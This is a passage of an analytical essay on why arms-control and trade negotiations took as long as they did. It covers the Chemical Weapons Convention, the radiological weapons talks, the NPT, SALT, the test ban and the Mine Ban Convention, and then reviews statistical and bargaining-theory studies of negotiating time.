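The two superpowers had meanwhile promised a joint initiative at their 1974 summit, and they held bilateral talks from 1976 to 1980. According to a U.S. State Department note, when the talks resumed in July 1977, the American representative, Adrian Fisher, suggested that the two sides agree on "key elements" and leave the treaty text to others. He wanted other states to have a real part in writing the convention, so that more of them would accept it. This approach departed from the one used for the biological and ENMOD treaties, which the superpowers had begun with identical drafts.

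The talks produced two joint reports, in 1979 and 1980, but no draft. Both governments agreed that the treaty should ban all chemical weapons, which largely ended interest in a partial ban like Japan's. That decision improved the treaty but probably slowed it, because negotiators now had to find rules for every relevant chemical. The reports endorsed a "combination of national and international measures" for inspection, but this wording hid a serious disagreement. The Soviet side accepted that one party could ask to inspect another's territory, but thought the other could refuse.

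The superpowers suspended the talks in 1980 as their relations worsened. The Pugwash Newsletter (1982), published by an international association of scientists, reported that the Geneva group was also making little progress, largely because of American allegations that lethal chemical weapons had been used in Afghanistan and Kampuchea.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1972 | Soviet-bloc draft without international inspection |
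| 1976–1980 | American and Soviet bilateral talks |
| 17 March 1980 | Geneva committee sets up a working group |
| 18 April 1984 | American draft, soon the basis of the rolling text |
| 6 August 1987 | Soviet Union accepts mandatory inspection on demand |
| September 1989 | Superpowers agree to exchange data on their weapons |
| 1 June 1990 | Superpowers agree to destroy most of their stocks |
| 13 May 1991 | United States gives up its main conditions on stocks |
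| 19 March 1992 | Australia presents a complete compromise text |
| 22 June 1992 | Chairman presents his own draft |
| 3 September 1992 | Conference on Disarmament agrees on the text |
| January 1993 | Signing opens in Paris |
| 29 April 1997 | Entry into force |

The 1980 working group could define the issues but had no authority to negotiate a treaty. It received that authority in 1984, with an exception for "final drafting". Most delegations later wanted to remove the exception, which they thought showed a lack of commitment, but the United States resisted. The Conference on Disarmament's mandate for 1991 left it out.

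### Inspection on demand

Routine inspections would cover sites that a government had declared. Negotiators also wanted "challenge inspections" to check undeclared sites, in which one party demands access at short notice to a site in another party's territory.

Vice President George Bush presented the American draft in April 1984. It let a party inspect military and other government sites with 48 hours' notice, and the host could not refuse. A separate article let the host refuse inspections of private sites, because the US Constitution protects people and companies against unreasonable searches. Soviet delegates objected that this would open most of their economy, which the state owned, while American companies could keep inspectors out. The United States partly answered the objection in 1986 by extending the mandatory inspections to private facilities that supplied goods or services to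 a government.

A request would also have had to go through a panel of five countries that always included the United States and the Soviet Union, which gave the superpowers a formal role in deciding which suspicions justified an inspection.

In 1986 Britain suggested a compromise under which a government that wanted to protect a site could offer something short of full access, such as letting inspectors observe it from outside or take samples nearby. Bernauer thinks this proposal prepared the way for the Soviet change of policy. On 6 August 1987 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted mandatory challenge inspection. His government later went further than the British proposal and agreed to inspections anywhere, with no alternatives to full access.

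The dispute over challenge inspection continued after agreement in principle. Argentina, Brazil, India, Yugoslavia and China worried that a hostile government could use an inspection to embarrass them or gather intelligence. In 1989 the American delegate described his country's position as "identical" to the Soviet one, but other members still had to accept it. The United States, Britain, Australia and Japan submitted another proposal in July 1991, and the question was still part of the final bargaining in June 1992.

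### Stockpiles

The biological treaty could simply require its parties to destroy their weapons within nine months. Nobody could destroy the main chemical arsenals that quickly, so negotiators settled on a ten-year deadline and then had to decide which weapons each country would destroy, and when.

The superpowers first needed to know what chemical weapons existed. The Soviet Union did not admit to having any until March 1987. That December it put its stock at no more than 50,000 tons. NATO estimates had usually been higher, in some cases as high as 700,000 tons, but by the end of 1989 the United States had reportedly lowered its estimate to about the Soviet figure. By then the United States had disclosed where its weapons were but not the total amount, while the Soviet Union had disclosed its total but not the locations. The agreement of September 1989 provided for the two countries to exchange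 the missing information, with inspections in its second phase.

Agreeing on the order of destruction was harder. If every country destroyed the same share of its stocks each year, countries with large stocks would still have useful arsenals after the smaller arsenals had become negligible. France proposed in 1987 that each party be allowed to keep or build a "security stockpile" of 1,000 to 2,000 tons during the ten-year destruction period. Nearly every other delegation objected, because a treaty against chemical weapons would then have let some countries start making them. France withdrew the proposal in September 1988.

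The United States had a similar worry. It was replacing old weapons with binary ones, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart and combine them to make a nerve agent. Production was behind schedule, and in 1989 officials reportedly considered asking for the right to keep making them after the treaty took effect. President Bush, who took office that year, also proposed keeping 2 per cent of American stocks until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. The Soviet Union rejected that condition. Critics could reasonably object that other governments had little reason to disarm completely before the United States did.

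In June 1990 the superpowers agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to reduce their stocks to 5,000 tons each by 2002. On 13 May 1991 Bush dropped the remaining conditions. He committed the United States to destroying all its chemical weapons within ten years of the treaty's entry into force and, if Moscow joined the treaty, to giving up the right to retaliate with them. He also asked the Conference on Disarmament to set a target date and, if necessary, to meet continuously until it finished.

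### Factories, trade secrets and lists of chemicals

Many of the ingredients of nerve agents are also used to make pesticides, whereas few factories handle the materials needed for a nuclear weapon. Destroying existing chemical weapons would achieve little if a chemical company could quietly make more, so inspectors needed access to civilian plants that had never produced a weapon.

In the mid-1980s the Soviet bloc suggested banning commercial production of a whole family of phosphorus compounds used in nerve agents. Western governments objected that this would interfere too much with legitimate industry. In 1985 Sweden proposed a more practical method, which sorted chemicals into three groups by the risk of their use in weapons and set separate rules on declarations, production and inspection for each group. This method became the basis of the treaty's lists of chemicals, known as schedules.

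Negotiators still had to decide which chemicals went on which list. They disagreed about whether to judge a chemical by its toxicity, its purpose or the risk it posed to the treaty. Some laboratories needed small amounts of the most dangerous substances to develop protection against them, so the text had to allow limited production at a supervised site. In 1989 delegates also argued about a fourth list, for extremely toxic chemicals that could be used as weapons but weren't yet. Most of this work had no equivalent in the negotiations on outer space or the seabed.

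Companies mainly feared losing trade secrets. An inspector who saw a production line or its records might learn something that a competitor would pay for. In October 1987 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90 per cent of American chemicals, announced its support for the treaty but asked for better protection of confidential information. It opposed expanding the planned inspections in any way and said no routine system could be foolproof.

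Governments involved companies in the work. Industry representatives met the negotiators in Geneva from 1987, and by 1989 associations from the United States, Canada, Europe, Japan and Australia were attending together. Many countries also held practice inspections at their own plants. In one, described in FAS's timeline, American officials spent three days at a private factory in February 1989 to see whether they could inspect it without seriously disrupting its work. By that summer the rolling text had a separate annex on confidential information.

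That September, 66 governments met chemical companies at a conference in Canberra, where the companies jointly supported a complete ban for the first time. The companies promised to keep advising negotiators and to set up an industry forum in Geneva. Their support probably also helped with ratification later, since companies that had helped design the inspections had less reason to fight it.

Industry entered late because companies saw little reason to work on a treaty nobody expected to be finished soon. Bernauer dates their interest to 1986 and 1987, when agreement suddenly seemed possible. If governments had consulted companies in 1980, some of the technical work might have been ready when the political deadlock ended.

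### What changed after 1987

Better relations between the superpowers removed the largest obstacle, the dispute over whether inspection would be compulsory. They also made other parts of the text easier to write. In 1988, for example, the two governments submitted a joint proposal on closing and destroying weapons factories. The other members accepted it, and those provisions were almost complete soon afterwards.

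Bernauer attributes the change in the Soviet bloc's position mainly to political changes inside those countries. The Geneva negotiators could not have brought about that change with a better procedure, but they had a detailed text ready when it came. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) still described the draft under negotiation as based on the American proposal of 1984.

But the superpowers could no longer finish a treaty by themselves. The 1989 session made no significant progress on challenge inspection or the order of destruction, although it had five working groups instead of three. At a conference of 149 states in Paris that January, some Arab governments said they could not renounce chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. Developing countries with growing chemical industries also objected to Western export controls, which they thought denied them useful technology.

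Other governments supplied the compromises that ended the talks. In March 1992 the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a full text that differed from American positions on several important issues. The United States still supported the effort, and 23 members publicly welcomed it. In June Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany, who chaired the committee, presented a draft that combined the agreed articles with his own solutions to the remaining disputes. His explanatory note (Conference on Disarmament, 1992) even covered the new organisation's cost and its host city.

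The rolling text had let each government defend its preferred wording article by article. Von Wagner's draft gave governments a simpler choice, which was to accept the compromise or risk the blame for blocking the treaty. The United States accepted on 23 July. On 7 August von Wagner proposed final changes to satisfy members that still objected. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that month that negotiators considered the verification measures among the most binding in any treaty. The 39 members agreed on a 190-page text on 3 September, according to the International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Agreement to Ban Protection, Use & Stockpiling of Chemical Weapons Is Reached* (1992). That was 73 days after von Wagner's draft appeared.

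The General Assembly endorsed the convention later that year, and about 130 states signed it in January 1993. It reached the required 65 ratifications in late 1996 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The United States had ratified it only four days earlier.

### Deadlock and technical work

Dorn (1994), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, counts "almost a quarter century of negotiations", which fits a start in 1968, when the subject reached the Geneva agenda. The drafting time is a little over eight years from the American text of 1984, or about twenty from the Soviet-bloc draft of 1972. The longer count shows more clearly how much of the time went into deadlock:

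| Period | Length | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 to March 1980 | About 8 years | No agreement on inspection and no group to draft a text |
| March 1980 to April 1984 | 4 years | No agreement on inspection and no authority to negotiate |
| April 1984 to August 1987 | 3 years 4 months | Compulsory inspection, with technical work under way |
| August 1987 to May 1991 | 3 years 9 months | Inspection rules, stockpiles, factories and lists |
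| May 1991 to September 1992 | 1 year 4 months | Final compromises |

The superpowers disagreed about the principle of compulsory inspection for roughly the first fifteen years, about three-quarters of the negotiations. Technical work filled most of the remaining five years and part of the period after 1984. It probably needed five to eight years altogether, and political deadlock took up the other twelve to fifteen. This division is rough because delegates worked on lists of chemicals while their governments were still arguing about inspection, and some of the later disputes, such as the one over the last 2 per cent of American stocks, were also political.

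Even the technical work took longer than necessary. The Conference on Disarmament normally met for only about six months a year, and Britain was still asking for year-round chemical talks in September 1989. Some work continued between sessions, so doubling the meeting time would not have halved the delay, but it might have saved a year or two after 1987. More meetings could not have made up for the fifteen years in which one superpower rejected the compulsory inspection that the other required in any treaty.

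## Slow superpower talks and fast treaties without superpowers

So far, texts that the United States and the Soviet Union wrote together have mostly moved faster than texts that many governments wrote. In 1963, for example, the two powers and Britain agreed to ban most kinds of nuclear test after ten days of talks. But the two powers needed almost three years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and nearly ten for two rounds of limits on their own missiles. In 1979 they agreed on the outline of a treaty against radiological weapons, which the other governments in Geneva never accepted. Some treaties have also moved quickly without the superpowers. In 1997 a coalition that did not include the United States, Russia or China negotiated a ban on landmines in under a year.

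| Negotiation | Period counted | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Radiological weapons | July 1979 to 1992 | 13 years, no treaty |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 to June 1968 | 2 years 10 months |
| SALT I | November 1969 to May 1972 | 2 years 6 months |
| SALT II | May 1972 to June 1979 | 7 years 1 month |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 15 to 25 July 1963 | 10 days |
| Mine Ban Convention | November 1996 to September 1997 | 10 months |

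Only the rows for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mine Ban Convention strictly measure drafting time. The first row starts from an outline, SALT I from the opening of talks, SALT II from the end of SALT I, and the test ban from the first meeting in Moscow.

### A joint text that other governments would not accept

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The United States suggested a ban in 1976, and the superpowers began private talks the next year. Their leaders announced an agreement at a summit in Vienna in June 1979, and on 10 July the two delegations presented it in Geneva. Both hoped to have a treaty ready for the General Assembly that autumn, according to the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Fortieth Meeting* (1979).

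That was optimistic but not absurd. The text closely resembled the Environmental Modification Convention, which had taken 16 months from the same point. It banned a weapon that no country was known to have, required no inspections, and referred suspected violations to a committee of experts and then to the Security Council.

Sweden raised the most damaging objection, which was that a country could contaminate a region by bombing a nuclear power station as well as by scattering radioactive dust. It wanted the treaty to forbid both. *New Types and Systems of WMD* (Zaleski, 2011), a history by a former UN disarmament official, describes how this proposal came to dominate the talks. The danger seemed much less hypothetical after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad in June 1981. Several states supported Sweden's proposal, while others complained that it enlarged the treaty and would prolong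 the negotiations.

Other delegations disliked the scope of the text for different reasons. Some wanted it to cover every weapon that uses radiation. Sweden suggested including particle beams, which the Netherlands thought belonged elsewhere. Another proposal would have added commitments on nuclear disarmament, although the superpowers had carefully exempted nuclear explosives. Some delegations probably wanted more because the two governments with the largest nuclear arsenals were asking everyone else to renounce only radioactive dust.

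The committee could not decide whether it was writing one treaty or two. It separated radiological weapons from attacks on nuclear plants in 1982, put them back together in 1984 and separated them again in 1987. By 1992 the draft on radiological weapons was well advanced, but delegates still disagreed about its scope and its definition of the weapons. They also disagreed about which nuclear plants to protect. The working group asked the Conference on Disarmament for guidance and never met again. In 2002 Germany suggested returning to the subject because of fears that terrorists might build a "dirty bomb", but nothing came of it.

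The superpowers no longer chaired the Geneva committee, and their own relations were deteriorating. Their separate talks on chemical weapons stopped in 1980.

Low stakes probably contributed too, since governments had little to lose whether or not they agreed on a ban on radiological weapons. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, notes that many delegations gave the subject low priority, partly because governments had kept their past work on the weapons secret. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested them extensively before giving them up by the late 1950s. Zaleski considers the weapons militarily useless, since they disable soldiers slowly and contaminate ground that the attacker may want to cross.

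### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the superpowers' allies

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars all but five of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. The superpowers wrote most of it between themselves, and they were slow because the United States could not agree to a text without its European allies.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took 1,030 days from the American draft of 17 August 1965 to the General Assembly's vote on 12 June 1968. The American and Soviet governments spent 737 of those days reaching the identical but incomplete drafts of August 1967, and another 147 adding the missing article on inspections. Other states then had 146 days to discuss a complete text and obtained several amendments, as *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009) records.

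The first dispute was over nuclear sharing. American officials had proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles that several allies, including West Germany, would own and crew together. The American draft banned transferring nuclear weapons only if they would come under the "national" control of a country that had none. According to the IAEA Bulletin, this left the United States free to supply them to a group of countries. The Soviet Union wanted to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons under any arrangement.

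The final wording bans transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", which rules out a jointly owned fleet, but it does not mention American weapons that stay under American control on allied territory. This omission made agreement possible. The United States explained its interpretation to its allies in written answers in April 1967. The omission also left the wording open to dispute, and in April 2015 Russia accused the United States and its allies of violating this article (Alberque 2017).

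The inspection dispute lasted longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspected some civilian reactors, but the six Common Market countries had their own inspection agency, Euratom. The Soviet Union, which refused inspections of its own civilian plants, insisted on IAEA inspections in all six countries except France, which already had nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens, and neither was sure it wanted to renounce nuclear weapons for good. West Germany had no seat on the Geneva committee, but it could hold up the treaty through Washington.

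In *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, Bunn (2006), one of the American negotiators, explains how the delegations resolved this. An official in Washington had suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside auditors, who would check the bookkeepers' work. The allies could not agree on the idea, and Bunn's instructions did not allow him to go further. He and a Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, discussed it anyway, on walks in the mountains near Geneva.

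With two colleagues they wrote an article that let countries make inspection agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". The phrase referred to Euratom without naming it. Neither delegation had permission to propose it, so the Americans reported it to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviet diplomats reported it to Moscow as an American one. The superpowers changed the article to satisfy NATO members and presented it on 18 January 1968.

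Bunn dates the draft without an inspection article to 1966. He probably means the drafts of August 1967, because the list of drafts in Shaker (2016) includes only a set of American amendments for 1966.

The compromise also left detailed inspection rules for later. Euratom's members, apart from France, signed the treaty in 1968 but refused to ratify it until they had rules they could accept, which they negotiated at the IAEA in the early 1970s. Including those rules in the treaty would presumably have delayed it by several years.

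### Counting missiles

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) involved only the United States and the Soviet Union. No committee or General Assembly had to approve the results. The first round still took 30 months, five times as long as the Outer Space Treaty.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements, which President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

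Inspection was not the obstacle this time, because each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. Both promised not to interfere with these checks or deliberately hide their launchers from them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) distinguishes such agreements from later ones under which the two countries also declared their weapons and inspected each other's sites.

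The difficulty was deciding what would count as equal. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department account, describes two very different arsenals. The Soviet Union had more land-based missiles, some of which could carry much heavier loads. The United States had more long-range bombers and was fitting its missiles with several warheads each, aimed at separate targets. A limit on missiles would therefore have favoured the United States, which could put more warheads on each one, while a limit on warheads would have restricted the Americans first. The United States also had to defend allies overseas, whereas the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours.

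During the talks, the Soviet Union also went from about 1,000 land-based missiles to about 1,500, while the American total stayed at 1,054. The longer a government kept building, the more missiles a freeze would preserve, which gave it some reason to take its time.

The Interim Agreement avoided the question of equality by leaving each side with roughly what it had. A country could add launchers on submarines if it retired older ones, and could modernise its missiles within set dimensions. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on a missile. Leaving these subjects for SALT II made it possible to finish in 1972.

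SALT II took another seven years. Shaker lists the parts of the 1979 agreement, which were a treaty, a protocol, a statement of principles for later talks and separate statements on the Backfire, a Soviet bomber. These parts suggest how hard it was to fit everything into one text. The two sides disagreed about whether the Backfire could reach the United States, and therefore about whether it should be counted. Negotiators of the outer space and seabed treaties never had to settle a question like this, because neither superpower had the weapons those treaties banned.

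Brezhnev and President Carter signed SALT II at the same Vienna summit where they announced their agreement on radiological weapons. The Senate never approved SALT II.

### Ten days in Moscow

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks in Moscow on 15 July and initialled the text on 25 July. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts twelve days of negotiation, and ADST (2016), an oral history project for American diplomats, counts 21 days to the signing on 5 August. Both counts leave out most of the negotiation, which took place before the Moscow talks.

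The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. Serious talks began in 1958, after scientists from both sides concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete ban. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes the five years of argument that followed, mostly about inspections. The United States wanted inspectors to be able to visit the sites of suspected tests, but the Soviet government thought the inspectors would be spies. The talks collapsed in 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

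In September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect without inspections. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed such tests, refused. In December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept at most two or three inspections as part of a complete ban, but the Americans wanted more.

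On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and accepted a test ban that didn't cover underground tests, which was close to what the West had proposed 22 months earlier. According to the U.S. State Department, he repeated in the first Moscow meeting that he would allow no inspections. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, saw no point in arguing. He and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, said they would have preferred a complete ban but would accept the limited one. The Americans also noticed that no Soviet geophysicists, the experts on underground tests, would answer their calls. This suggested that Moscow had already decided against a complete ban.

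The main question was therefore settled on the first day. The remaining talks dealt with a non-aggression pact that Khrushchev wanted but did not insist on, how to bring in France, and whether governments that some parties did not recognise could join. Harriman thought Khrushchev was in a hurry because a treaty with many members would isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist movement.

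The treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963, less than three months after the Moscow talks began, but it still allowed underground tests. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised them an aggressive programme of underground testing, and such tests continued for about three decades. By ending the most visible fallout from American and Soviet tests, the treaty also reduced public pressure for a complete ban. Governments did not finish negotiating one until 1996, and it is still not in force.

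Still, taking the smaller agreement was probably right. Khrushchev had ruled out even a single inspection, and the United States would not sign a complete ban without inspections. Waiting would most likely have meant more atmospheric tests, after a great many in 1962.

### Banning landmines without the major powers

The Mine Ban Convention began after negotiations under a consensus rule failed to ban landmines. More than 40 states wanted a ban, but a conference in Geneva in May 1996 only tightened an older agreement on the weapons. Canada invited the states in favour of a ban to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. His request surprised the governments present, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), a history by two Red Cross officials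 who attended the negotiations.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 October 1996 | Axworthy sets the deadline |
| November 1996 | Austria circulates its first draft |
| February 1997 | 111 governments comment on it in Vienna |
| 14 March 1997 | Second Austrian draft |
| April 1997 | Meeting on verification in Bonn |
| 14 May 1997 | Third Austrian draft |
| June 1997 | 97 states endorse the aims of the treaty in Brussels |
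| 1 September 1997 | Final negotiations open in Oslo |
| 18 September 1997 | Adoption |
| 3 December 1997 | Signing opens in Ottawa |
| 1 March 1999 | Entry into force |

Austria had brought a draft to the October meeting, so work on the text could start almost at once. Austria alone did the drafting throughout and revised the text after each round of comments. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (Casey-Maslen, 2010) dates each version. Ten states, including Canada, Mexico, Norway and South Africa, formed a core group to support the process.

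The organisers also limited voting in Oslo to states that had signed the Brussels declaration, which committed them to a comprehensive ban. Another 59 states that had attended the Brussels meeting without signing could observe the final negotiations but not block them.

The rules for Oslo allowed a two-thirds vote when consensus failed. No vote took place, but Velin (1997) explains in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that the rule let the chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, follow the majority instead of waiting for the last objector. African states, about a third of the participants, wanted no exceptions and together had enough votes to defeat any.

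The United States, which had announced only on 18 August that it would take full part, tested these rules with several demands. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea, to keep a weapon that scatters anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines, and to have a right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked. One proposal would have reclassified the anti-personnel mines as devices to protect the anti-tank mines, which a negotiator compared to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

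On 16 September the Americans asked for a day's delay to consult, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* (1997). They then withdrew their demands rather than lose a vote, and the conference agreed on the text the next day. Under a consensus rule, they could have delayed the text indefinitely.

The deadline also helped. Canada's invitation to sign in December stood regardless of what Washington decided, so a government could gain little by stalling. Participants did make concessions to states that accepted the ban but would struggle to carry it out. The time allowed for destroying stockpiles rose from one year in the first draft to four in the treaty, and the time for clearing mined land rose from five years to ten, with extensions possible.

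They also settled for light verification. Some governments wanted detailed inspections, while others thought a clear rule mattered more. The Red Cross urged them not to let verification stand in the way of the ban. The treaty requires annual reports and allows fact-finding missions. One senior source told Velin that accepting this loose system amounted to telling Russia, China and India to go away. Delegates in Oslo, however, did not expect China or Russia to sign any clear ban, and saw little point in weakening the text for the United States if those two would stay out anyway.

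The method was not a one-off. A similar coalition adopted a ban on cluster munitions in Dublin in May 2008, again outside the UN.

The landmine treaty took only ten months to draft, partly because the process left out the countries that most wanted to keep the weapon. By November 2026 it had 162 parties, but Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, a report from the news agency AFP, lists the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel among the 35 states outside it. Still, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

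But the treaty's members still have neighbours outside it. Russia never joined, so its extensive use of mines in Ukraine does not break the treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia, and has since made and used new mines. It remains bound by the treaty, and Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful.

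## What statistics and bargaining theory say about delay

Researchers have measured the length of several hundred international negotiations and found that talks usually take longer when more countries take part and when the agreement has no expiry date. Neither effect is large enough to explain why the Law of the Sea Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention took so long. According to bargaining theory, delay can also arise because each government has an incentive to demand too much when all of them must agree.

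### How long agreements usually take

The broadest data come from Gilligan and Simonelli's *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006), which records the length of talks, the first proposer and the number of negotiating states for 170 agreements on many subjects. Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011) analyses 168 agreements and measures the time from the first written proposal to signature, which is usually longer than drafting time.

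By this measure, multilateral agreements since 1945 took 2.9 years on average, and security agreements first proposed by a great power took 3.2 years. Guest (2023) used these averages in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* to help estimate that an AI agreement would take about four years.

The same measure makes some of the Cold War treaties look much less unusual:

| Treaty | First written proposal | Signing opens | Time |
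|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | May 1966 | January 1967 | Almost 9 months |
| Environmental Modification Convention | September 1974 | May 1977 | 2 years 8 months |
| Seabed Treaty | August 1967 | February 1971 | 3 years 6 months |
| Law of the Sea Convention | August 1967 | December 1982 | 15 years 4 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | September 1969 | January 1993 | 23 years 4 months |

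Simonelli may have dated some of these proposals differently, but the Seabed Treaty and ENMOD took about as long as the average agreement. Only the Outer Space Treaty was clearly fast, while the two slowest treaties took about five and eight times the average. However, that average covers agreements of every kind, and some presumably dealt with much easier subjects than weapons.

Simonelli's main finding is that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, security agreements took longer to negotiate and other agreements took less time. She also tested whether the number of parties and the duration of the agreement affected negotiating time.

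The reason may be that governments welcome an organisation's expertise on a subject like shipping but want to control talks about their own weapons. Or organisations may propose security agreements mainly on subjects the major powers have avoided, in which case the subject rather than the proposer would cause the delay. Governments made the first proposal for all five treaties in the table, so the finding does not show whether a superpower's proposal moves faster than one from a country like Malta.

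### The effect of more countries

Moser and Rose directly examined how the number of countries relates to the length of negotiations. The 88 regional trade agreements they studied, from 1988 to 2009, took an average of 28 months from the announcement of talks to the announcement of a deal.

They used a hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. For negotiations, the "hazard" is the rate at which unfinished talks conclude. If 100 negotiations are unfinished at the start of a month and four conclude during it, the hazard is 4 per cent a month. The model starts from a baseline rate, which can change as talks go on, and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic of the negotiation.

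Moser and Rose estimated a coefficient of −0.642 on the logarithm of the number of partners. Doubling the partners therefore multiplies the rate by 2 to the power of −0.642, or about 0.64. In the example, the rate would fall from 4 per cent to about 2.6 per cent a month. If these rates stayed constant, the average negotiation would take 39 months instead of 25.

Talks between countries from different regions also took longer, concluding at about half the rate of talks within one region. Richer countries and countries more open to trade finished sooner, but the members' populations and existing trade with each other made no measurable difference.

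The number of countries cannot explain the difference between the fast and slow treaties. The Outer Space Treaty's subcommittee had 28 members and the Law of the Sea conference had 160. If the trade estimate held for these negotiations, the conference would have taken about three times as long as the subcommittee, but it took fourteen times as long. The gap is even larger for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated it, had 39 members and should have needed only about a quarter more time than the subcommittee, but it took more than sixteen times as long. The comparison is rough because it applies a result about trade to weapons and assumes a constant rate, but more precise figures would be unlikely to close gaps this large.

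The estimate is also less secure than Moser and Rose suggest when they call their results robust. The effect of the number of countries survives most of their checks, but when they control for the involvement of the European Union, the United States and other trade blocs all at once, the coefficient falls to −0.504 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Many of the agreements with long lists of signatories probably involve the EU or another bloc, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the number of countries from the effect of negotiating with a bloc.

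It is also unclear whether each additional country adds delay or whether most of the delay comes from going beyond two. In a version of the model that only compares two-country agreements with larger ones, the two-country agreements concluded at about 2.8 times the rate of the others. This is consistent with the idea that two governments can settle a text faster than many can, although two trading partners usually have fewer reasons to distrust each other than the superpowers had.

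American participation was associated with faster talks, by about half, but the effect was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. This is also a poor test of superpower leadership, because it measures only whether the United States took part, not who wrote the text or whether a rival power helped.

### Why world trade talks got longer

Moser and Rose also list the rounds of world trade talks since 1947:

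| Round | Dates | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | 1950–1951 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | 1955–1956 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960–1962 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964–1967 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973–1979 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986–1994 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | From 2001 | 153 | More than 123, unfinished in 2012 |

They write that the length of the rounds "has grown consistently with the number of participants". This is only partly true. The Torquay round had 38 participants and took seven months, while the next two had 26 participants and took 16 and 22 months, so something other than the number of participants was already slowing the talks.

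The agenda is the most likely cause. The first round reduced 45,000 tariffs, as Moser and Rose point out, but negotiators can trade tariff cuts one product at a time. Later rounds took on subjects that reach further into domestic law. The Tokyo round produced rules on subsidies and technical standards, and the Uruguay round added services and intellectual property and created the World Trade Organization. Governments had also made many of the easier tariff cuts by then. The number of participants grew along with the number of subjects, and nine rounds are far too few to separate their effects on delay.

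Studies of smaller trade agreements suggest that content affects how long they take to negotiate. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* (Mölders 2016) found that deeper agreements took longer. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich 2016) studied 198 trade negotiations after 1990 and measured how far each planned agreement went beyond what its members had already accepted elsewhere. Democracies generally finished faster than other governments, but their leaders became reluctant to commit once an agreement required new commitments on about a fifth of the provisions in their usual agreements. Services, investment, intellectual property and product standards caused the most difficulty.

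Moser and Rose found no significant difference in negotiating time between agreements on goods alone and agreements that also covered services. This doesn't contradict the later studies, because Moser and Rose's data don't distinguish a short chapter on services from a very demanding one.

Lechner and Wüthrich also found that countries starting from very different model agreements were less likely to begin talks at all. Contrary to their expectation, the difference did not make talks longer once they had begun. If governments begin formal talks mainly when they are already fairly close, the length of those talks is a poor measure of how hard the subject is. The same caution applies to the superpower-led treaties. Negotiators in Moscow finished the test ban in ten days, but Khrushchev had already accepted its main terms.

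### Bargaining harder over permanent terms

A treaty's expected duration can also affect how long it takes to negotiate, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998. If governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, a treaty is easier to enforce, because a government that cheats loses many years of cooperation. But the terms are harder to agree on, because each government will live with them for longer and so has more reason to hold out for better ones.

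In an invented example, two governments disagree about a clause worth $10 million a year to whichever of them wins it, and each year without a treaty costs each of them $20 million. If the treaty will last five years, the clause is worth $50 million, so holding out to win it is worthwhile for at most two and a half years. If the treaty will last thirty years, the clause is worth $300 million, and holding out can be worthwhile for up to fifteen years. (This ignores that governments usually care less about distant gains.) Each side may keep waiting in the hope that the other will give in first.

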